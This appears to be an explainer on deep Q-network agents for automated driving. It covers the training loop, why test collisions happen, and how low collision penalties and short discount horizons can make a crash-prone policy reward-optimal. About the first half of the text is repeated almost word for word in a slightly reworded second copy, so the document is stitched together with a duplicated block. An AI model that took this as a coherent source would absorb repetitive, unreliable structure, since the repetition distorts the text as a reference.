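# Value-based reinforcement learning for automated driving: unstable policies, collisions and safety assurance

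## How a value-based agent learns to drive

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. In automated driving, researchers use it for decisions that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to pull out into traffic or whether to change lanes. A value-based agent is a reinforcement learner that learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action available in a given situation. It takes the action with the highest estimate and does not learn a separate rule for how to behave.

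The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. DQN became known in 2015 for outplaying people at various Atari video games, as Murphy recounts in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and driving researchers soon adopted it. Most of them train and test their agents only in simulation, as Hoel, Wolff and Laine noted in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), so the field's collision figures mainly describe simulated driving, and any conclusions about real roads have to be inferred from them.

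### A truck at a crossroads

In one scene that Hoel and colleagues simulated, a 12-metre truck starts 200 metres from an intersection without traffic lights and must give way to crossing cars. Its target speed is 15 metres per second, and obstacles hide part of the crossing road. Once a second, the agent chooses whether to stop, cruise or go.

The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. In this example, it consists of the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every other vehicle within 200 metres that is not hidden by an obstacle. The actions are "stop", which brakes for the stop line (or as hard as possible if the truck has already passed it), "cruise", which holds the present speed, and "go", which adjusts the speed towards 15 metres per second as if the road ahead were empty. The reward is the score for each step. The truck gets 10 for getting across,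 −10 for a collision, −10 for coming within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthways or 1 metre sideways, and 0 the rest of the time. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. The truck's is 0.95, so a successful crossing ten seconds away is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, about 6.0, and one thirty seconds away is worth about 2.1. The reward includes no penalty for waiting, so only the discount discourages it. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T suits an agent that expects to act for about T steps, so 0.95 means a horizon of around twenty steps. That is twenty seconds for the truck, which chooses once a second, but it would be two seconds for an agent that chose ten times a second. This difference is easy to miss when copying settings between simulators.

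The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. The word "afterwards" matters. The value of cruising for one more second includes the chance to brake in the next, if a car appears and there is still room. For the best possible policy the Q-values, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all next actions a′

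Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward for this step, and s′ is the next state. E is an average over everything the agent cannot predict, such as whether an approaching car will turn off. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An agent that knew Q∗ could take the highest-valued action every time (the greedy policy), and no other policy would earn more of that reward. Nobody can fill in a table of Q∗ for every combination of positions and speeds, so DQN fits a network to the equation instead.

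### The training loop

The truck's network takes in the state and puts out three numbers, one for each action. It starts from random weights. Training then repeats six steps, which Hoel and colleagues ran with the following settings:

1. **Act.** Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability it takes a random one, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. That probability fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 500,000 steps.
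2. **Store the experience.** Every step yields a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The record goes into a replay buffer with room for 500,000 of them.
3. **Sample a batch.** Once 50,000 steps have gone by, the program starts drawing 32 records at random from the buffer for each update. Consecutive seconds of one drive look much alike, and a random draw breaks up that similarity. It also lets a single record serve in many updates.
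4. **Form the target.** For each record the program computes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). It takes the Q-values in this expression from the target network, an older frozen copy of the network in training. If the truck crossed or collided on that step, there is no next state to value, and the target is the reward alone.
5. **Update the network.** The program shifts the weights so that the estimate for the recorded action moves closer to its target.
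6. **Refresh the target network.** Every 20,000 steps the program copies the current weights into the frozen copy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the truck cruises for a second and nothing happens, so the reward is 0. The target network's estimates for the next state are 3.1 for stop, 4.0 for cruise and 4.6 for go, so the target is 0 + 0.95 × 4.6 = 4.37. If the current estimate for cruising is 3.9, the update raises it.

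Most of that target is itself an estimate by the network. Training on such a target is called bootstrapping, and it makes the network slow to learn from actual outcomes. A collision first changes the estimated value of the action taken one second before impact, then of the action a second before that. Because the target network stays frozen between refreshes, this information moves back roughly one second of driving per refresh. The target network is frozen for stability, since the target would otherwise move with every update. Hoel and colleagues trained for 3 million steps, or about 150 refreshes and 35 days of simulated driving, which took 12 hours on a desktop computer.

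Small choices in this loop can change how the truck behaves. The simulator ends an episode after 100 seconds, because a truck might otherwise wait at the line for ever, but the state does not include the elapsed time. Hoel and colleagues left the last record of each timed-out episode out of the buffer. If they had stored it as an ordinary ending, the network would have learned that waiting sometimes leads to no further reward. This would have lowered the estimated value of waiting and favoured pulling out.

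Three modifications to DQN are common. In double DQN, the current network selects the best next action and the target network supplies that action's value, which reduces plain DQN's tendency to overestimate. If the current network ranked cruise first in the invented example, the target would be 0.95 × 4.0 = 3.80 rather than 4.37. A dueling network separately estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action over the others, then adds the two. Murphy recommends it where many actions have similar values. Prioritised replay draws records with large prediction errors more often than others.

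The core of DQN has changed little in a decade, and driving researchers freely combine these extensions to it. Hoel and colleagues combined double DQN with a dueling network, and *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses the same combination. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) applies double DQN to vehicles joining a platoon, a string of vehicles that travel together under automatic control.

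### Learning values or learning a policy

Policy-gradient methods learn the policy directly. They represent it as a network, which typically outputs a probability for each action, and adjust the network's weights to raise the expected reward. Actor-critic methods train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates values to guide the actor. Driving research uses both kinds of method as well as DQN. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA. More than 80% of them used model-free methods, which learn from experience without a model of how traffic moves; the main examples were DQN and two policy-learning methods, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic.

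Murphy points out that policy gradient methods provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge when a neural network replaces its table of values. However, policy gradient updates are noisy and learning is slow.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) also describes a difference in how behaviour changes during training. In an actor-critic method, each experience adjusts the actor directly, whereas in DQN it adjusts the estimate for one action, and behaviour in that state changes only if a different action then has the highest estimate. A value-based driver can therefore go through many updates with no visible effect and then switch from "stop" to "go" on the next one.

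### Which decisions go to the agent

Value-based agents suit driving tasks with a small set of actions, largely because the Bellman equation requires finding the action with the highest value. With three actions, or nine, the program can compare every value and pick the largest. Steering angle and throttle vary continuously, so finding the best setting would take a search at every step. Murphy lists several workarounds, but driving researchers commonly let the agent choose from a few manoeuvres and leave the continuous part to conventional control. In the truck, the agent chooses "stop", "cruise" or "go", and a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, turns that choice into an acceleration between −3 and +1 metres per second squared.

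Gap acceptance, the choice of when to enter or cross a stream of traffic, was an early use. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the car's path in advance and let DQN settle only the timing. They tried three menus:

- wait or go, with no way back after "go"
- accelerate, decelerate or hold speed, at every moment along the path
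- wait, creep forward or go

Giving the agent more control over its speed made learning harder. The agent that controlled its speed throughout trained on a million simulated runs per scenario, against 250,000 for the wait-or-go agent, and needed each car's time to collision as an extra input to perform comparably. But when obstacles blocked the view, the wait-or-go agent collided regularly. A driver in that situation has to edge forward to see, and the agent could not learn to do this because it could only choose to wait or go.

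Xie and Liu give the agent finer control of speed, with a choice of nine accelerations from −4 to +4 metres per second squared every quarter of a second. In *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ronecker and Zhu, 2023), a DQN handles highway lane changes by choosing a target lane and how far ahead to reach it. A planner then fits a smooth curve to that point, a simple controller keeps the distance to the car in front, and the agent may revise its choice five times a second. The simulated car follows the curve perfectly, so the simulation excludes crashes caused by steering errors, which can happen on a real road.

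### Four causes of a collision

A test collision by a value-based agent has four possible explanations, which require different remedies. The collision may have been unavoidable, the reward may have made the risk worth taking, the agent may have learned incorrectly, or the situation may have been unlike anything in training.

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every path the vehicle can physically follow ends in a crash. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it this way for aircraft. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) tests for it in cars, using a solver that searches for any evasive trajectory given the recorded movements of everyone else and the limits of tyre grip. If the solver finds none, the moment counts as unavoidable.

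Simulation studies often use cruder rules to decide whether a collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed. At 15 metres per second, the distance ahead is just under 19 metres. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7.0 metres per second squared. In one set of 300 simulated runs, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner.

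These labels depend heavily on the vehicle and on how far back one looks. The truck can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so from 15 metres per second it needs 37.5 metres to stop, twice what the *Teach-to-Crash* rule allows. If a car comes out from behind an obstacle when the truck is 30 metres from the crossing point, the truck cannot stop in time. The policy can still be at fault for a collision that is unavoidable at that moment, because a slower approach would have left room to stop.

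Whether a slower approach counts as better depends on the reward. With sparse crossing traffic, the DQN agent that Hoel and colleagues trained drove through at full speed whenever it saw no crossing car, and it collided in about one test in ten. By their analysis this policy maximises the expected reward: most of the time nobody is coming, and arriving early pays. Longer training would only have confirmed it. (The rate itself means little for real roads, because the crossing cars in this simulator never brake for the truck. The researchers set it up that way to get more collisions to compare.)

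A collision is a failure of learning if a better policy for the same reward would have avoided it. This is hard to show without computing the better policy. Xie and Liu could compute it because their other cars move at constant speed, so an optimiser with full knowledge of the traffic can search for the best sequence of accelerations from each starting position. Each search takes about six minutes, which is too slow for driving but acceptable for a benchmark. The optimiser found a collision-free sequence from all 4,500 starting positions, while the trained DQN agents still collided in 79 of 20,000 runs on test positions from the same four traffic layouts. Since those collisions were avoidable, the reward did not favour them and the layouts were familiar, the remaining explanation is a failure of learning. I would also include poor inputs in this category, such as the coarse grid of car positions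 that Isele and colleagues suspected of causing their few collisions with unobstructed views.

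## How a value-based agent learns to drive

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. In automated driving, researchers use it for decisions that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to pull out into traffic or whether to change lanes. A value-based agent is a reinforcement learner that learns to estimate the reward that will follow each available action in a given situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not learn a separate rule for how to behave.

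The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. DQN became well known in 2015 for outplaying people at various Atari video games, as Murphy recounts in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and driving researchers soon adopted it. Most of them train and test their agents only in simulation, as Hoel, Wolff and Laine noted in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), so the field's collision figures mostly come from simulators, and applying them to real roads requires inference.

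### A truck at a crossroads

In one scene that Hoel and colleagues simulated, a 12-metre truck starts 200 metres from an intersection with no traffic light. Its desired speed is 15 metres per second. It has to give way to crossing cars, but obstacles hide part of the crossing road. Once a second, the agent chooses whether to stop, cruise or go.

The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. Here, that is the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every other vehicle within 200 metres that no obstacle hides. The agent can choose from three actions. "Stop" brakes for the stop line, or as hard as possible if the truck has already passed it. "Cruise" holds the present speed, and "go" aims for 15 metres per second as if the road ahead were empty. The reward is the score for each step. The truck receives 10 for getting across, −10 for a collision, −10 for coming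 within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthways or 1 metre sideways, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ once for every step of delay. The truck takes one step per second and its γ is 0.95, so a successful crossing ten seconds away is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, about 6.0, and one thirty seconds away is worth about 2.1. Only this discount discourages waiting, because the reward includes no penalty for it. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a discount of 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to act for about T steps, so 0.95 means a horizon of around twenty steps. That is twenty seconds for the truck but two seconds for an agent that chooses ten times a second, a difference that is easy to miss when copying settings from one simulator to another.

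The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. The word "afterwards" matters. The value of cruising for one more second includes the chance to brake in the next, if a car appears and there is still room. For the best possible policy the Q-values, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all next actions a′

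Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward for this step, and s′ is the next state. E is the average over everything the agent cannot predict, such as whether an approaching car will turn off. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that knew Q∗ could take the highest-valued action every time (the greedy policy), and no other policy would earn more of that reward. There are too many combinations of positions and speeds to list Q∗ in a table, so DQN fits a network to the equation instead.

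### The training loop

The truck's network takes in the state and puts out three numbers, one for each action. It starts from random weights. Training then repeats six steps, which Hoel and colleagues ran with the following settings:

1. The agent acts. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it takes a random one, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. That probability fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 500,000 steps.
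2. The program stores the experience, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The record goes into a replay buffer with room for 500,000 of them.
3. Once 50,000 steps have gone by, the program starts drawing batches of 32 records at random from the buffer. Consecutive seconds of one drive look much alike, and a random draw breaks up that similarity. It also lets a single record serve in many updates.
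4. For each record the program forms a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). It takes the Q-values in this expression from the target network, an older frozen copy of the network in training. If the truck crossed or collided on that step, there is no next state to value, and the target is the reward alone.
5. The program updates the network, shifting the weights so that the estimate for the recorded action moves closer to its target.
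6. Every 20,000 steps the program refreshes the target network by copying the current weights into it.

Suppose the truck cruises for a second and nothing happens, so the reward is 0, and the target network's estimates for the next state are 3.1 for stop, 4.0 for cruise and 4.6 for go. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target is 0 + 0.95 × 4.6 = 4.37. If the current estimate for cruising is 3.9, the update raises it.

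Most of that target is itself an estimate by the network. Training on such a target is called bootstrapping, and it means that observed outcomes take time to spread through the value estimates. A collision first changes the value of the action taken one second before impact, then of the action a second before that. Since the target network stays frozen between refreshes, this information moves back roughly one second of driving per refresh. The target network is frozen for stability, because the target would otherwise move with every update. Hoel and colleagues trained for 3 million steps, enough for about 150 refreshes and equal to about 35 days of simulated driving. The training took 12 hours on a desktop computer.

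Small choices in this loop can change how the truck behaves. The simulator ends an episode after 100 seconds, because a truck might otherwise wait at the line for ever, but the state doesn't include the elapsed time. Hoel and colleagues left the last record of each timed-out episode out of the buffer. If they had stored it as an ordinary ending, the network would have learned that standing still sometimes ends the episode with no further reward. That would have lowered the estimated value of waiting and made the truck more likely to pull out.

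Three modifications to DQN are common. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value, which reduces plain DQN's tendency to overestimate values. If the current network ranked cruise first in the invented example, the target would be 0.95 × 4.0 = 3.80 rather than 4.37. A dueling network separately estimates the value of being in a state and the advantage of each action over the others, then adds the two. Murphy considers this helpful when many actions have similar values. Prioritised replay samples records with large errors more often than records the network already predicts well.

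The core of DQN has changed little in a decade, and driving researchers freely combine these variants of it. Hoel and colleagues combined double DQN with a dueling network, as did *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) applies double DQN to vehicles joining a platoon, a string of vehicles that travel together under automatic control.

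### Learning values or learning a policy

Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy itself as a network, typically one that outputs a probability for each action, and adjust its weights to raise the expected reward. Actor-critic methods train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates values to guide the actor. Driving researchers use both kinds of method as well as DQN. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 studies that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA. More than 80% of them used model-free methods, which learn from experience without a model of how traffic moves. The main examples were DQN and two policy-learning methods, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic.

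Policy-based methods have better theoretical guarantees. Murphy points out that policy gradients provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge once a neural network replaces the table of values. However, policy gradient updates are noisy and progress is slow.

Actor-critic methods and DQN also differ in how behaviour changes during training, as Xie and Liu describe in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). In an actor-critic method, each experience adjusts the actor directly, whereas in DQN it adjusts the estimate for one action. Behaviour in that state then changes only if the adjustment alters which action has the highest estimate. A value-based driver can therefore go through many updates with no visible effect and then switch from "stop" to "go" on the next one.

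### Which decisions go to the agent

Value-based agents suit driving tasks with few possible actions, largely because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions. With three or nine actions, the program can compare all the values and pick the largest. Steering angle and throttle vary continuously, so finding the best setting would require a search at every step. Murphy lists several workarounds, but driving researchers commonly have the agent choose from a few manoeuvres and leave the continuous part to conventional control. In the truck, the agent chooses "stop", "cruise" or "go", and a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, converts that choice into an acceleration between −3 and +1 metres per second squared.

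Gap acceptance, the choice of when to enter or cross a stream of traffic, was an early use. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the car's path in advance and let DQN settle only the timing. They tried three menus:

- wait or go, with no way back after "go"
- accelerate, decelerate or hold speed, at every moment along the path
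- wait, creep forward or go

Giving the agent more control over its speed made learning harder. The agent that controlled its speed throughout trained on a million simulated runs per scenario, compared with 250,000 for the wait-or-go agent, and needed each car's time to collision as an extra input to perform comparably. But the wait-or-go agent collided regularly when obstacles blocked the view. A driver in that situation has to edge forward to see, and training could not teach the agent to do this because its available actions did not include it.

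Some agents control speed more finely. Xie and Liu's agent picks one of nine accelerations, from −4 to +4 metres per second squared, every quarter of a second. In *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ronecker and Zhu, 2023), a DQN handles highway lane changes by choosing a target lane and how far ahead to reach it. A planner then fits a smooth curve to that point, a simple controller keeps the distance to the car in front, and the agent can revise its choice five times a second. The simulated car follows the curve perfectly, so the simulation leaves out crashes caused by steering errors, which can happen on a real road.

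### Four causes of a collision

When a value-based agent collides in a test, the collision may have been unavoidable, the reward may have made the risk worth taking, the learning may have gone wrong, or the situation may have been unlike anything in training. These explanations call for different remedies.

In robotics, a vehicle is in an inevitable collision state when every path it can physically follow ends in a crash. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses this definition for aircraft. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) computes whether a car is in such a state. Given the recorded movements of other road users and the limits of tyre grip, a solver searches for an evasive trajectory. If it finds none, a collision counts as unavoidable from that moment.

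Simulation studies use cruder rules to decide whether a collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the forward threshold is just under 19 metres. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates unavoidable collisions from planner failures by the braking needed to prevent them, with a threshold of 7.0 metres per second squared. Of nine collisions in one set of 300 simulated runs, four were unavoidable and five were planner failures.

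These labels depend heavily on the vehicle and on how far before the collision one looks. The truck can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so from 15 metres per second it needs 37.5 metres to stop, twice what the *Teach-to-Crash* rule allows. If a car comes out from behind an obstacle when the truck is 30 metres from the crossing point, the truck cannot stop in time. A slower approach would have left room to stop, so a policy can still be at fault for a collision that was unavoidable by the time the car appeared.

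Whether a slower approach counts as better depends on the reward. With sparse crossing traffic, the DQN agent that Hoel and colleagues trained drove through at full speed whenever no crossing car was in view, and it collided in about one test in ten. By their analysis this policy maximises the expected reward: most of the time nobody is coming, and arriving early pays. Longer training would only have confirmed it. (The rate itself means little for real roads, because the crossing cars in this simulator never brake for the truck. The researchers set it up that way to get more collisions to compare.)

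A collision is a failure of learning if a better policy for the same reward exists and avoids it. This is hard to establish unless somebody can compute the better policy, as Xie and Liu did. The other cars in their study move at constant speed, so an optimiser with full knowledge of the traffic can search for the best sequence of accelerations from each starting position. Each search takes about six minutes, which is too slow for driving but acceptable for a benchmark. The optimiser found a collision-free solution from all 4,500 starting positions. The trained DQN agents still collided in 79 of 20,000 runs, on test positions from the same four traffic layouts they had trained on. Since those crashes were avoidable, the reward did not favour them and the layouts were familiar, the remaining explanation is the learning. Failures of learning also include those caused by poor inputs, such as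 the coarse grid of car positions that Isele and colleagues suspected of causing their agent's few collisions with an open view.

The remaining explanation is that the situation was unfamiliar to the agent. Hoel and colleagues trained an agent built from ten Q-networks among cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second. When they raised the top speed to 25 in tests, collisions increased significantly. In one test, the agent pulled out in front of a car approaching at 23 metres per second. Tests with the same traffic as in training would not have exposed this problem. Unfamiliarity can be hard to distinguish from faulty learning, because a dangerous situation may occur in the training traffic but so rarely that the buffer holds hardly any record of it. Hoel and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the agent's collisions at ordinary speeds.

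## Why the reward can make a risky policy optimal

A Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so an agent with perfect Q-values will accept some chance of a collision whenever the rewards from the other outcomes are high enough to make up for it.

### Full speed past a blind corner

This is clearest for the truck at the crossroads when traffic is sparse. Hoel and colleagues released a car onto the crossing road every ten seconds on average. Each car had a desired speed of 10 to 15 metres per second and either went straight on or turned right. The truck again received a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 each for a collision and a near miss, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. They trained each type of agent five times with different random seeds, then tested them all on the same 1,000 new episodes.

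One study compared DQN with a quantile network, a value-based agent that estimates the whole range of returns an action might lead to. A return is the total discounted reward from a given moment onwards. One version of the quantile network chose the action with the best average return, as DQN does. Another chose the action with the best average over the worst half of its possible returns.

| Agent | Maximises | Collision rate | Average crossing time |
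|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | average return | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| Quantile network | average return | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Quantile network | average of the worst half | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

The two quantile networks have the same structure, so the difference between them comes from what they maximise. The faster one, which maximises the average return, did not underestimate the danger. In one test episode, the truck approached the junction at 15 metres per second while an obstacle hid a car coming from the west. Both versions estimated a small chance, below 10%, of a negative return from driving on, but the faster one collided and the cautious one got through safely. The collision rate also varied little between training runs (the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points), so bad luck in training probably did not cause the crashes.

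### The break-even collision probability

The crossing times allow a rough calculation of how much risk this reward makes worthwhile. At the start of an episode, a crossing that takes 15.8 seconds is worth 10 × 0.95^15.8, or 4.45. One that takes 24.0 seconds is worth 2.92. Suppose the fast policy collides with probability p, at about the moment when it would otherwise have finished crossing, and the slow policy never collides. Driving fast then pays as long as

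(1 − p) × 4.45 − p × 4.45 > 2.92

The risky policy is worth more than the slow one until its collision probability p reaches about 17%. If each collision also incurs the near-miss penalty, the total penalty is 20 and the break-even probability falls to about 11%. The quantile network's collision rate of 10.8% is below both thresholds, but only just below the second. On these numbers, its policy is worth 3.49 without the near-miss penalty and 3.01 with it, compared with 2.92 for the slow policy.

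The calculation compares only two policies, although the truck could also slow down a little. It uses average crossing times and leaves out near misses and the slow policy's 0.1% crash rate. It still shows that this reward makes a collision rate of about one in ten worthwhile.

In general, if G is the reward for crossing, C the total cost of a collision and d the number of steps that caution adds, the break-even probability is

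p\* = G × (1 − γ^d) / (G + C)

Anyone designing a reward can work this out before training anything, given a guess at the delay.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published driving rewards. They compared three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one where the car never leaves its parking space. The reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when

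G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is now the total undiscounted reward for the trip and p is the probability of success. In their worked example, the three trips score 10 for success, −10 for the crash and −5 for staying parked. Driving then pays with as little as a 25% chance of success, which for a trip of one kilometre means a collision every 0.83 kilometres.

This calculation was possible for nine published rewards, and seven of them scored the crash above staying parked. The reason is often clear from the reward's terms. For example, a highway agent by Min, Kim and Huh earned up to 1 point per step for speed and lost 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

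The reward that Isele and colleagues used for occluded intersections was one of the two that passed, but it was still lenient on collisions. It gave 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Ignoring the small time penalty during the crossing itself, an agent that would otherwise wait out the 60-second limit gets a higher expected reward by going unless the chance of a collision is above about 36%.

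Knox and colleagues estimate that none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have been acceptable. The figures for human drivers are rough, all nine rewards are several years old, and one was for a racing game, but the gap is so large that these caveats hardly matter. Low collision penalties are common in this research, and an agent that crashes after training with one may have learned its task correctly.

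### Raising the collision penalty

The obvious remedy is to increase the collision penalty, and calculations support this up to a point. With the truck's crossing times, a total penalty of 100 per collision lowers the break-even to 3.1%, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 0.34%. A total penalty of only about 22 would have made the full-speed policy worse than the slow one. For an agent that collides in one test in ten, checking the penalty is a sensible first step.

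Setting the penalty becomes a problem when the target is a collision rate that would be acceptable on a road. The penalty has to be about 3.4 million to bring the break-even rate down to one collision in a million crossings. Almost every crossing then returns 10, and one in a million returns −3.4 million. The standard deviation of the return, measured at the moment of crossing, is about √0.000001 × 3.4 million, or 3,400. The choice between driving fast and driving slowly depends on a difference of only about 3.4 points in the average return. Averaging the results of 12 million crossings would still leave a standard error of about 1 point.

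Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made the general version of this argument. They considered a manoeuvre that scores between −1 and 1 when there is no accident and −r when there is one. An accident with probability p lowers the average score by pr. If pr is tiny, the learner may do better with a reckless policy that completes more overtakes. To hold accidents to probability p, the designer therefore needs r to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return is then at least

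pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is close to pr² for such large penalties. With an accident probability of one in a billion, their example of an acceptable figure, r must far exceed a billion and the variance must far exceed a billion too.

The variance argument made by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns policy gradients. These methods multiply by the return of a whole episode when estimating how to adjust the policy, so a huge variance in returns makes the estimates vary hugely too. DQN does not work this way, because each of its targets contains only one step of reward. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that if an accident has probability p per episode, a learner needs 1/p episodes on average to see one, and this applies to any method that learns from experience. The truck's 3 million training steps amount to about 190,000 fast crossings. A policy that crashed once in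 a million crossings would probably have completed them all without a collision, so the network would have had no data from which to learn how rare such collisions are.

DQN has its own difficulty with very large penalties. Hoel and colleagues considered raising the collision penalty and warned that rewards of very different sizes cause numerical problems that can disrupt training. The Huber loss, a standard protection against these problems, would also cancel much of the penalty. They trained with this loss, which limits how much a large error can affect the network's weights. With their threshold of 10, an error of 3 million has no more effect than an error of 10. In a one-step version of the truck's problem, where the outcome is −3.4 million once in a million times and 10 otherwise, the estimate that minimises this loss is almost exactly 10, while the true average is about 6.6. The network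 would therefore learn to treat fast driving as practically free of risk, despite the enormous penalty.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller penalties on driving agents trained on stored data from the MetaDrive simulator. The reward subtracted weighted penalties for crashing and speeding, with the speeding weight fixed at 1 and the crash weight set to 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. Raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations, and no setting satisfied the safety limits. These agents learned a separate policy network and could not gather new experience, so the result does not apply directly to DQN. It is still evidence against assuming that an agent's collision rate will fall as the penalty rises, as the break-even formula implies for a perfect learner.

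*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a less drastic way to change the penalty, which is to make it grow with speed at impact. This at least gives a reason for the number chosen. The review notes that existing safety standards offer no definition of safety that a reward designer could use. The most cautious reward that Knox and colleagues examined also depended on speed, with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Such a reward gives an agent an incentive to slow down even where this cannot make the collision less likely.

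A heavy penalty could teach an untrained agent not to move at all. To avoid this, the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as driving improves. This helps the agent early in training, but it doesn't make one-in-a-million accidents appear in the data.

Penalising near misses gives the agent more to learn from, since they happen more often than collisions, but the agent may then maximise a proxy for safety. Of 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 rewarded or penalised how the car drove as well as the results. One, for example, penalised every lane change, which would also discourage the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

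### How far ahead the agent looks

The truck took so much risk partly because of its discount factor. The goal reward and the collision penalty come at about the same time, so discounting hardly changes their relative weight. But it does change how much reward the truck loses by arriving 8.2 seconds later. The table applies the break-even formula to that delay, with the goal reward kept at 10.

| Discount factor per second | Approximate horizon | Break-even if a collision costs 10 | Break-even if it costs 20 |
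|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 s | 29% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 20 s | 17% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 s | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 s | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the policy more cautious here than tripling the collision penalty does. Agents retrained with these settings would have somewhat different crossing times, so the percentages are approximate.

A low discount factor does further harm when the agent earns reward along the way, for example for speed, because that reward comes immediately while the collision penalty comes later and is discounted. CIRL, a camera-based driving system that Knox and colleagues included in their review, used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a horizon of about one second. Its penalty for hitting a vehicle was 100. A vehicle with the truck's brakes needs five seconds to stop from 15 metres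 per second, but a penalty five seconds away counts for only 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a point. The penalty becomes large only when such a vehicle can no longer stop in time.

The horizon depends on the length of a step, which varies widely between studies. Most of the rewards in the review were used with a discount factor of 0.99. With steps of 33 milliseconds, this gave a racing agent a horizon of 3.3 seconds, while an agent that chose an action every two seconds had a horizon of 200 seconds. Nine of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely left out some of this information, and the reviewers had to ask the authors for it.

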